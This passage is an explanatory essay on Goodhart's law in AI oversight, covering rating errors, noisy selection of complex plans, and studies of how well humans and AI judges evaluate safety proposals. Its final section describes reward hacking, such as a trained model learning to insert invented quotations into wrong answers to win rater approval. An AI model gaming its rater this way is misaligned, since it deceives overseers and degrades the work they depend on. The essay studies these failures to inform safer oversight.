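The rater who is exact outside −1 to 1 gives a weak outcome, because average quality stops at 1 even though quality has no maximum. Catastrophic Goodhart, where average quality returns to that of a random choice, is also weak. The rater with errors of ±v² gives a strong outcome. Independence rules out strong outcomes because it keeps the average quality of the selected plans at or above the average of all plans.

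Papers define "benign Goodhart" differently. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term for cases where quality has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, the outcome in the normal model can be benign even when quality has the lighter tail.

The names also describe the direction of the limit but not the size of the loss. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's own example of a strong outcome, the result is at most one point worse than random choice, because quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the worst plans are worth 0. The error is always positive and tends to be largest on the worst plans. If the smallest possible error is 1 point, then a plan of quality v has an error above x with probability e^(−v(x^k − 1)). Across all plans, the chance of an error above x is 1/x^k, a power law whose tail is lighter when k is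 larger.

With k = 2, a plan worth 0.01 has an error above 10 more than a third of the time. For a plan worth 1, the chance is e^(−99), or practically zero. Selecting for very high ratings therefore selects nearly worthless plans, and the average quality of plans rated above a high bar t is approximately 1/t^k. Subtracting the average error from every rating would make the rater right on average overall, but it would not change the ranking.

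The formula implies that average quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, a surprising result that Majka and El-Mhamdi point out. At a bar of 100, average quality is about one ten-thousandth with k = 2 and about one millionth with k = 3. This happens because low quality causes large errors in this model, so when large errors are rarer, it takes a worse plan to produce one.

This holds only for high bars, as a direct calculation of average quality shows.

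| Bar | Heavier tail (k = 2) | Lighter tail (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

At a bar of 10, the lighter tail is much better because large errors are rare enough that a fair share of the plans that pass are truly excellent. The plans that pass are worth slightly more on average than a random plan, which is worth 1 point. By a bar of 20, excellent plans are too rare to help. Under independence, a lighter tail in the error helps strong selection. Here it helps at first and then does harm as the bar rises, so a developer cannot tell from the tail alone whether stronger selection is safe.

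### Is the error a real quantity?

All of these examples write the rating as true quality plus an error. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas caution that there may be only pairs of numbers, a rating and a quality, and that the difference between them could be an unnatural thing to single out. They think writing the rating as a sum is fairly natural, but they do not argue for it there.

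A critic later took this point further in an online discussion with Kwa. Writing the rating as quality plus error (U = V + X) suggests that every rating contains some true quality, which the error merely disturbs. The critic argued that in a serious failure, the rating may not reflect quality at all. One can call any two unrelated functions the rating and the quality, and define the error as the difference between them. When the rating is at its highest, the error will usually be large and the quality unremarkable. The error will also depend on quality, because it is calculated by subtracting quality from the rating. On this view, a reward model may match human judgement on familiar examples almost by coincidence, and the two may be unrelated on unfamiliar ones.

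Kwa agreed that independence was probably the biggest weakness of the 2023 work, but defended the framing. The error has a natural meaning when quality includes something the rating leaves out, for instance because it never came up in the training data, or when the rating rewards something that is not part of quality, such as a trick that fools the overseer. Developers also train a reward model to approximate human judgement, so the two agree because of features that are really in the data. Kwa granted that those features might not be additive or independent.

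The critic's example is the case in the covariance table where c = −1 and a = 1, so the rating has no connection with quality. The notation can represent this case, but it oddly describes a rater who ignores quality as making an error that falls by exactly one point for each extra point of quality. The example also shows how strong the independence assumption is. If the error is independent of quality, an extra point of quality always adds a full point to the rating on average, even for plans unlike any the rater has seen.

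So the objection succeeds against independence, but it doesn't rule out subtracting quality from the rating. We can do that whenever the two are on the same scale, without assuming anything about how the rater works. Problems start when we assume that the difference behaves like random noise.

A reader's review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes a similar complaint, using smiles as an example. Smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but in a world with many more lifelike dummies than people, counting smiles would not measure happiness. People choose a measure because it works in ordinary conditions, but strong optimisation can lead to conditions where it is unrelated or even opposed to the goal.

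In the same discussion, Kwa thought we might still be able to prove something useful by assuming that the rater is unbiased instead of assuming independence. The rater who is exact outside −1 to 1 is a counterexample to the simplest theorem of that kind, even with light-tailed errors. A workable theorem would also have to limit how the errors change with quality.

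## What if complex plans matter more and are harder to check?

In the late 1990s, the Gates Foundation began paying for smaller schools in the United States. Reformers at the time pointed out that small schools were unusually common among the best performers. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) examined both the best and worst performers among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade reading scores. Six of the 50 highest scorers were among the smallest 3% of schools, about four times their share, but so were nine of the 50 lowest. Overall, size made almost no difference to fifth-grade scores.

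A school's score is an average over its pupils, so its chance variation is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of pupils. This variation is four times as large for a school that tests 20 pupils as for one that tests 320, so a few gifted or disruptive children can greatly raise or lower the small school's score. In eleventh grade, larger schools did better on average, yet small schools were still overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. A group can therefore have many members at the top of a ranking even when it is worse on average, but such a ranking doesn't show that the group is worse. MDRC's *Small Schools* cites a 2014 study in which graduation rates at New York City's small schools improved by 9.5 percent.

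Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, found the same thing in North Carolina, which honoured the 25 schools whose pupils gained most in a year. The smallest tenth of schools were 23 times as likely to win as the largest tenth, although their average gains did not differ significantly. Chance and other passing influences accounted for 56% of the variance in gains among the smallest fifth of schools and 34% among the largest fifth. Combined with the total variances, these shares suggest that lasting differences between schools were roughly 1.4 times as wide among the smallest fifth as among the largest, and errors roughly 2.2 times as wide. So small schools really did differ more from one another, but their scores were also less reliable.

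The height of the bar matters too, because noise helps a candidate that would normally miss the bar and hurts one that would normally clear it. California gave awards to schools that met a modest target, which most schools beat, but every large enough ethnic or low-income group within the school also had to meet a target. Kane and Staiger found that volatile scores lowered a school's chances of winning these awards.

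### When some estimates are noisier than others

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named a related problem. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are one point apart, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The 0.54 comes from a correction Smith and Winkler issued in 2007; the original paper had 0.22.

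Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that an option can disappoint and still have been a good choice. If all the errors have the same spread and the options come from the same pool, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. That changes when the spread of the errors differs between options. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimation error had a standard deviation of 50 for 15 "grounded" programmes and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Choosing only among the grounded programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

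Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate according to its own error, which here means multiplying grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. An estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 if it is grounded and 50 if it is speculative. But caution can go too far. Henderson and Newton (2013) note in *Making the cut* that ranking by strength of evidence instead of size of effect fills the top of the list with whatever happens to be measured precisely.

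In titotal's simulation, the speculative programmes had a wider range of errors but not a wider range of true effects. Complex plans may have a wider range of both, so it matters how much wider each one is.

### How complexity could widen both

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* does not address how fast effects and errors grow as plans become more complicated. One way to estimate this is to count a plan's parts. Suppose each part does 1 point of good or harm, independently of the others. The total effect then has a standard deviation of 10 for a plan with 100 parts, compared with 1 for a plan with a single part. If the reviewer misjudges each part by 1 point, also independently, the total error has the same standard deviations, so effects and errors grow at the same rate.

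But the reviewer may also have to judge how the parts interact, and a hundred parts form 4,950 pairs. If few pairs interfere with each other, but the reviewer is independently off by about 1 point on each, those errors alone give the total a standard deviation of about 70. A single wrong belief that makes the reviewer overrate every part by 1 point produces an even larger total error of 100.

Delayed feedback makes this worse. A reviewer who approves a small fix may see the result within a week and learn from it, but the effects of a reorganisation may take years to appear, and by then the reviewer may have approved many similar plans.

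Errors can also grow more slowly than effects. If the 100 parts succeed or fail together, the total effect is +100 or −100, while the sum of independent mistakes about the parts still has a standard deviation of 10.

A reviewer might also rate only the parts of a plan and ignore how they interact. The error is then the interactions' effect on the plan's value, with the sign reversed, and it may be very large. Plans rated 8 are still worth 8 on average if the interactions' effects average zero whatever the parts are worth. Ignoring interactions is much less harmful than guessing wildly with errors of the same size, unless interactions tend to do harm.

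### A model of complexity

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a plan of complexity k has quality V = kA and rating error X = k^g·B, where A and B are independent standard normal variables. Quality then has a standard deviation of k, and the error has a standard deviation of k^g. As complexity increases, the spread of errors grows at the same rate as the spread of quality if g = 1, and faster if g is larger.

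At a fixed k, quality and error are independent and normal, so the expected quality of a plan rated u is u times quality's share of the rating's variance:

E[V | U = u, k] = u·k²/(k² + k^(2g)) = u/(1 + k^(2g−2)).

If g = 1, this is u/2, half the rating, whatever the plan's complexity. The plan with the highest rating is therefore still the best bet, even though error and quality are dependent in the pool as a whole.

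The larger g is, the lower the expected quality of a complex plan with a given rating. For example, a simple plan with k = 1 and a rating of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. A complex plan with k = 10 and a rating of 20 has an expected quality of 10 if g = 1, 1.8 if g = 1.5 and 0.2 if g = 2. When g = 2, the complex plan is rated 17 points higher than the simple one even though its expected quality is lower.

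Complex plans may still be worth considering when g = 2, because the best-rated of many complex plans has a rating far above 20. The table shows the results of best-of-1,000 when all the candidates have k = 10.

| g | Average rating of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 22.9 |
| 1.5 | 108 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 326 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 1,026 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 simple plans, the winner has an average rating of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3. At g = 2, the winning complex plan is still better on average, even though 99% of its rating is error, because complex plans differ so much in quality that even very noisy selection finds a good one. This advantage disappears at about g = 2.15.

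That comparison assumes that the developer chooses which kind of plan to rank. If the pool is mixed and the developer sees only ratings, a higher rating can mean lower expected quality. Suppose g = 2 and 90% of plans are simple. A plan rated 4 is 92% likely to be simple, and its expected quality is 1.8. Only one simple plan in 130 million is rated above 8, so a plan rated 8 is almost certainly complex, and its expected quality is 0.08. Expected quality doesn't return to 1.8 until the rating is nearly 190.

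The expected quality of very highly rated plans depends on how complex plans can get. Suppose there is no limit, and the chance that a plan's complexity exceeds k is 1/k⁴. The error is then normal among plans of the same complexity but heavy-tailed over the whole pool, so testing the rater on plans of similar complexity would reveal only light tails. A very high rating u usually comes from a plan with complexity near u^(1/g). Substituting this into the formula shows that expected quality scales roughly as u^((2−g)/g). It rises in proportion to the rating at g = 1 and as the rating's cube root at g = 1.5. At g = 2 it levels off at about 1.6, and for larger g it falls towards zero.

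The average quality of the selected plans never falls below zero, however. In this model, plans at each level of complexity have an average quality of zero, and the error is independent of quality among plans of equal complexity. The guarantee for independent errors therefore applies at each level separately, so the selected plans are on average no worse than random ones.

### If the average complex plan does harm

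The guarantee for the whole pool disappears if complex plans are worse on average. Suppose plans with k = 10 are worth −5 on average and simple plans still average 0. The expected quality of a complex plan rated u is then −5 + (u + 5)/(1 + k^(2g−2)). For a rating of 20, that is 7.5 at g = 1, −2.7 at g = 1.5 and −4.8 at g = 2. A complex plan is more likely to be worth having than not only if its rating is above 5 at g = 1, 50 at g = 1.5 or 500 at g = 2.

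Now suppose we choose the highest-rated plan from a pool of 90 simple plans and 10 complex ones. A plan picked at random would have an average quality of 0 if the complex plans average 0, and −0.5 if they average −5. The highest-rated of the 90 simple plans would have an average quality of 1.7.

| g | Winner's quality, complex plans average 0 | Winner's quality, complex plans average −5 |
|---|---|---|
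| 1 | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

In the bottom right cell, selection lowers average quality by 3 points. Nearly every winner is complex, which alone lowers the average from −0.5 to −5, and picking the best-rated of the ten complex plans recovers only 1.5 points. At g = 1, the same choice among ten recovers about 11 points, which more than offsets the loss from the shift towards complex plans.

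More candidates would eventually help, because even among complex plans a higher rating is weak evidence of a better plan. But at g = 2 it takes about two million candidates, in the same proportions, for the winner to be better than a random plan. With that many candidates, the best-rated simple plan would average 3.5. If the harm grows with complexity, so that plans of complexity k average −k/2 and k has no limit, then for any g above 1 the average quality of the accepted plans falls without limit as the rating threshold rises.

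Whether selection helps depends on how fast errors grow compared with effects, and on the average value of complex plans. The error's dependence on quality is not enough to determine this, because it is present in every row of the table.

Overrating complex plans has little effect on their expected quality when the ratings are mostly noise. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* suggested that uncertain programmes also tend to have inflated estimates, because weaker studies overstate effects. But if the rater adds 5 points to every complex plan at g = 2, the expected quality of a complex plan rated 20 falls by only 0.05. If complex plans are really 5 points worse on average, it falls by nearly 5, because such a noisy rating leaves the estimate close to the average for complex plans.

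### If the worst plans are more extreme than the best

A plan can also have more room to do harm than to do good. Gui and colleagues assume that quality has a fixed range and that rating errors are normal, with a spread that depends on quality. They prove that as selection gets stricter, the selected items converge on the quality level with the widest errors, even if it is the worst level. In their example, the rating is quality multiplied by a noisy factor, so errors widen in proportion to how far quality is from zero. Selection then converges on the worst possible outcome whenever that outcome is further from zero than the best one.

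How soon this matters depends on how much the two kinds of plan differ. Suppose half of all plans are worth +10 and are rated with an error of standard deviation 10, while the other half are worth −20 and are rated with an error of standard deviation 20. If a plan must be rated at least 40 to pass, the bar is 3 standard deviations away for both kinds, and one plan in 740 passes. At a bar of 60, harmful plans outnumber good ones by 110 to 1 among those that pass. But if the harmful plans are worth −11, with an error of standard deviation 11, the two kinds are equally likely to pass only at a bar of 220, which is 21 standard deviations away and stricter than any real selection process would be.

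### When larger claims come with larger errors

Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument about charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Some critics wanted GiveWell, which evaluates charities, to recommend whichever charity had the highest estimated benefit per dollar, however rough the estimate. Karnofsky compared this to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to every beer. Its formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

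In the formal version, Karnofsky assumed that the true value of an action is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If someone estimates that an action is worth x, and the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of x, the estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + x²). The action's expected value is then x/(1 + x²). This is highest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5, and it falls as the estimate grows, to about 0.1 at x = 10 and about 0.01 at x = 100.

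An ordinary safety margin does not have this effect. A donor might assume that any such claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless and so multiply it by 0.0001. A claim of one million would still come out at 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula gives one millionth.

In Karnofsky's model, unlike the complexity model, only the errors grow with the claim, while the standard deviation of true values stays at 1. If actions with large claims came from a group whose true values also had a standard deviation of x, their expected value would be x/2, which again rises with the claim. The conclusion that big promises are worth less than small ones therefore depends on assuming that the true values of ambitious projects come from the same distribution as those of ordinary actions.

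The philosopher Toby Ord objected to that assumption in the comments under GiveWell's post. Ord agreed that rough estimates need shrinking, but thought that a normal or log-normal distribution was wrong for extreme cases. Some health programmes, for example, save more money than they cost, so their benefit per dollar has no upper limit. A reader of *The best cause will disappoint you* similarly objected that causes differ so much in their true value that errors in the estimates are a minor worry. These objections are strong where true effects vary widely, but they don't settle the matter for complex plans, because errors in estimating their effects may vary even more.

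Karnofsky also worried that if donors ignore how reliable an estimate is, a charity gains by announcing an ambitious programme and disclosing little about it. Kane and Staiger noticed a similar incentive for large schools, which could improve their chances of an award just by splitting into smaller units. Anyone who proposes plans to a reviewer would likewise have a reason to make them complicated.

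Applying the model to real plans requires an estimate of g. Kane and Staiger could make such an estimate for schools because pupils take tests every year, so whatever did not last could be treated as error. A plan has no equivalent of next year's test. Asking the same reviewer to read it again would reveal careless slips, but the reviewer would probably repeat any misunderstanding, which would then look like real quality. Estimating g therefore requires plans whose true worth someone has established in another way, and those are usually the simpler ones.

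## Do human raters err more on complex or better work?

Estimating g for alignment research requires evidence about how well people judge that research. Researchers disagreed about this well before anyone measured it. Much of the argument took place in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), in which Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just good enough to take over alignment research from people.

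John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that choosing strategies because they look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. Wentworth argued that among all the ten-page documents a reviewer would call good proposals, the ones that really are good must meet a further complicated requirement, and each such requirement makes the set exponentially smaller. Another participant guessed that of all 10,000-bit strings, 2^200 might look like promising proposals and 2^100 might be correct. A random pick from the promising ones would then be correct about once in 10^30 tries.

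Paul Christiano, who had earlier run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, answered that the same count applies to proposals written by people. Wentworth replied that people can draw on knowledge of how they arrived at their own proposal, as well as the finished text. They disagreed partly about where the candidates come from. The count assumes that the source selects only for looking good. Even if the rater's errors are independent of quality, the only guarantee is the average quality of what the source produces.

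Christiano agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but expected good work to become the easier way to pass when the evaluation is long and includes informed critics looking for flaws. Christiano placed alignment somewhere between mathematics, where people recognise solutions far more easily than they find them, and fields that rest on complicated judgements. Wentworth thought evaluation was easy only in fields that already have robust definitions of their main concepts, which alignment lacks. Christiano answered that good definitions are also easier to recognise than to invent.

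In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike made the broader claim that evaluation is easier than generation, calling this a very general principle and applying it to alignment research. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledged exceptions such as encryption, which is easier to apply than to break, but maintained that the principle holds for academic research. In the 2022 comments, Leike wrote that ordinary RLHF would be enough for the first useful system if unaided people never accepted a bad proposal, but thought this unlikely and put more hope in reviewers with AI assistance. Leike also thought accepting bad proposals matters much more than rejecting good ones, because a developer can always generate more.

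Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) traces the opposing intuition, that checking is easier than generating, to NP. That class is defined, roughly, as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from it can't show that checking is easy in general. Almost anyone can write a program that eventually stops, for instance, but no general method can tell whether someone else's program will. A reviewer has to assess whatever is submitted and can't keep to designs they understand, as an author can.

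Christiano responded that a reviewer can send back anything unclear. Someone who asked for a six-inch pile of sand and got one barely over six inches doesn't need a better ruler, because they can ask for a taller pile. A reviewer who treated plans this way would refuse any plan too complicated to check, even a good one.

Both sides mostly compare the effort of judging with the effort of producing, but the outcome of selection depends more directly on which bad proposals the reviewer overrates, and by how much. A reviewer who can judge a proposal in a hundredth of the time it took to write could still be wrong about the few proposals that get the highest ratings.

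### What lower accuracy can mean

Suppose three reviewers each check 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions to hard problems, and each judges 140 of the 200 correctly.

| Reviewer | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Flawed share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs equally both ways | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Strict | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Lenient | 100 | 60 | 38% |

All three reviewers are 70% accurate. Because half of all the solutions are flawed, any reviewer with accuracy above 50% accepts sound solutions more often than flawed ones. A developer who keeps the solutions these reviewers accept therefore does better than one who chooses at random, so a fall in accuracy from 95% on easy problems to 70% on hard ones is not enough to make selection harmful.

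It can become harmful if accuracy on hard problems drops below 50%, or if a lenient reviewer lets hard problems crowd out easy ones and most solutions to the hard ones are bad, as when complex plans averaged −5. With graded ratings, it can also become harmful if a few bad solutions are enormously overrated, which a count of right and wrong verdicts doesn't show.

An equally careful reviewer can also miss more flaws in a longer piece of work. Suppose each part of a plan has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the reviewer catches 80% of flaws and rejects any plan where they find one. Then 0.2% of accepted one-part plans are flawed, compared with 18% of accepted 100-part plans. Review still helps with the long plans, since 63% of them are flawed before review. If the reviewer caught only 40% of the flaws in long plans, 45% of the accepted ones would be flawed.

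### Crowdworkers, confident answers and complex language

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's style changes how many errors people find in it. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and in either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers marked a subset of 300 for each type of error to estimate which errors were really there.

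The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without a style instruction, when they actually contained fewer. Their average error therefore differed between these two kinds of answer by enough to reverse the ranking. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so having fewer errors doesn't mean they were more useful.

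The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, but the crowdworkers' estimates did not vary significantly with complexity. So the crowdworkers gave the complex answers too little credit for accuracy. Their average error changed again, but this time it went against better work rather than in favour of worse work. Long words are also a different kind of complexity from having many interacting parts, so the result is little evidence about ninety-page plans.

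In an earlier round covering 900 answers, the crowdworkers agreed least about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer, which is easier to judge because it takes no research. Factual errors also had much less influence than refusals on the overall quality scores given by a second group of crowdworkers, so a model could raise its score more by never refusing than by being right.

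Hosking and colleagues also paired questions with a model's answers to other questions. Crowdworkers marked these answers down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although their instructions were to judge facts in absolute terms. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgements. This makes the better answer easier to pick out, as a positive covariance does in the normal model.

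Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). They could not tell whether raters liked these traits or whether better answers happened to have them. They also found early signs that training on such scores makes models more assertive.

### Experts choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) later replaced crowdworkers with specialists and used proposals much closer to the ones Leike and Wentworth argued about. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers read the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

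Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If quality and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, and different researchers' errors are unrelated, this implies that the errors have about ten times the variance of quality. This estimate is rough because, with 370 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could easily be 58%, which would make the ratio about three.

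The ratio is high partly because the proposals compared came from one model and answered one question, so they may not have differed much in quality. But best-of-n also compares one model's answers to one question. In the normal model, a higher rating can indicate a worse plan only if errors vary more than quality. Nobody knows which proposals were better, so it is unknown whether higher ratings indicated worse plans here.

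Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. This could mean that the spread of researchers' errors differs between proposals and that they can partly tell when theirs is small. Or they may have felt confident when one proposal was much better than the other, in which case agreement would rise even if the errors had the same spread for every proposal.

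The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in 77% of cases. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. These figures describe the pairs experts found easiest to judge, so they can't be applied to the proposals experts found hard.

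Agreement also differs from accuracy. If two researchers are equally accurate, make unrelated mistakes, and agree 77% of the time, each picks the better proposal 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score only 87% on the benchmark. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

The time limits in *TASTE* gave researchers 150 minutes for 15 proposals, including discussion. One reader objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for a considered opinion. In 17% of the disagreements that came up in discussion, one researcher had misread the proposal, which more time might prevent. *TASTE* is therefore mostly evidence about short evaluations, where Christiano already expected reviewers to be easy to fool. It doesn't show whether reviewers would do better with a month and informed critics.

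AI judges did worse. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish the other models' results from chance, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

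Some of the models' errors were systematic. Their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The average error therefore depends on how closely a proposal follows the question. Best-of-n with such a judge would favour proposals that stick to the question over more valuable ones that depart from it.

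TASTE shows that experts' judgements of safety proposals are unreliable, which makes harmful dependence possible. It can't show whether their errors grow with a proposal's complexity or true quality, because it did not sort proposals by complexity and its labels are expert preferences.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even when a research problem has a definite answer, the people who write the answer key can make mistakes, and a better solver loses more marks to those mistakes. Suppose 4 of the reference answers on a 50-problem test are wrong. A model that solves half the problems loses about 2 marks it deserved, and a model that solves all of them loses 4. The average error therefore becomes more negative as quality rises, which narrows the gap between the two models' scores but leaves them in the right order.

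The models' ranking can reverse if one model makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key. That model would solve 46 of the 50 problems but score 50, while a model that solved all 50 would score 46. Selecting for high scores would then favour the model that repeats human errors.

Rechecking the answers marked wrong finds only some of these cases. A model's wrong answer that matches a wrong key gets full marks, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Finding these false positives would require also checking a sample of the answers marked right. This becomes more important as models improve, because errors in the key will cause a growing share of the disagreements between model and key.

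### What planted flaws can measure

One way to check reviewers' judgments is to give them work with known flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts confirmed that a solution was correct or marked where it went wrong. Some datasets used flawed solutions that models had already produced, while for others the researchers asked models to insert flaws, which experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

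With such data, a researcher can count missed flaws and false alarms separately, which is enough to distinguish the three reviewers in the earlier table. The marked locations also show whether a reviewer who rejects a solution has found the real flaw or objected to something harmless. A reviewer who correctly rejects a solution because of a harmless detail may miss a flaw of another kind.

Recchia and colleagues draw a related distinction about debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The judge may be less accurate on hard questions because the judge is less certain, without making systematic errors that reward dishonesty. Accuracy may also fall because the debaters make more false arguments, since arguing for the truth now helps them less. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, but marked flaws can help because they show whether the debaters point to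 real errors.

Planted flaws are less useful for estimating how often real work is flawed. The people who build a dataset choose its mix of sound and flawed solutions, while in real use the mix depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. This mix affects how many accepted solutions are flawed. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of flawed solutions and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If half of all solutions are flawed, 10% of the accepted ones are flawed. If 90% of all solutions are flawed, half of the accepted ones are, even though the reviewer's error rates haven't changed.

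Rare misses are also hard to rule out. A reviewer who catches all 300 planted flaws could still miss up to 1% of similar flaws, at 95% confidence. At a 1% miss rate, about ten of 1,000 flawed candidates would get through, and best-of-n might choose one of them.

FindTheFlaws also concentrates on flaws serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. A research plan may have no final answer to check, and its worst consequences may come from something no reader would mark as a mistake. Labelling solutions as sound or flawed puts a small loss and a disaster in the same category, so the labels can't show whether raters overestimate the most harmful plans the most.

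### Judging research by its results

For some research, experiments can replace the rater. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them. Scores measured how well the resulting solutions worked. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

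This measures quality without asking anyone's opinion, but each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work, and someone had to choose the problem and the measure of success beforehand. Anthropic used a similar approach for automated alignment research, in which AI agents looked for fixes to one known failure at a time and each fix was scored on safety benchmarks. It considered this comparatively safe to automate because success is measured by a benchmark. For tasks that are hard to supervise, it cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed.

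About 23% of the disagreements in TASTE came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work beyond the cases tested, and experiments could resolve many of these. Another 21% were about how much weight to give importance, feasibility and novelty. No experiment can decide that, so for those proposals the researchers would first have to agree on what true quality means.

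## What happens when a model is trained against the rater?

So far the candidates have come from a fixed source, and the rater has only chosen among them. Training on ratings changes the source so that it produces highly rated outputs more often, including those that the rater predictably overrates. A mistake too rare to notice in the original outputs can end up determining most of the ratings.

Training with a KL penalty shows how this happens. In the ideal case, training with a penalty of weight β multiplies each output's original probability by e^(U/β), where U is the rating, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the error X is independent of the quality V across everything the model could write, it stays independent, because e^(U/β) is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). The trouble comes from outputs that the original model almost never produces and for which the error does depend on quality.

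Suppose quality and error are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, for all but one output in a million. Those exceptions have a quality of −10, and the rater gives each of them 20 points. Someone who read 10,000 outputs from the original model would probably see none of the exceptions and find no link between error and quality.

| Penalty weight β | Share of rare outputs after training | Average quality |
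|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 28% | −2.4 |
| 1 | 99% | −9.9 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 turns a model slightly better than the original into one that does almost nothing but exploit the mistake.

Training can also teach a model when to use a trick. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions, and it adds an invented quotation to 1% of its answers, right and wrong alike. The quotation raises a right answer's chance of approval from 90% to 95%, and a wrong answer's from 30% to 70%. If the model can tell which questions it cannot answer, ideal training with β = 0.05 puts the quotation in 97% of wrong answers and under 3% of right ones. The rater then approves 69% of wrong answers instead of 30%. The trick was unrelated to correctness before training, but afterwards it appears almost only in wrong answers, even though the rater has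 not changed.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that learning human ratings perfectly would not solve this problem, and *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, starts from his argument. Raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so whatever predicts their ratings best must also predict their errors. An AI that maximised the predicted ratings would seek out the situations that people overrate. He expected this to be lethal if the AI did it perfectly.

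One participant in the dialogue asked why a slightly inaccurate reward model should be so dangerous. The other replied that small errors everywhere would be fine, but that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations. The first was not fully convinced that only large errors matter, because they had once set themselves a daily page target and drifted towards lighter books, though nothing unusual had happened.

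*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained to read handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples added for every correctly labelled one. The networks still read more than 90% of new digits correctly, though they needed more training data. This result might suggest that biased ratings would reduce performance only slightly.

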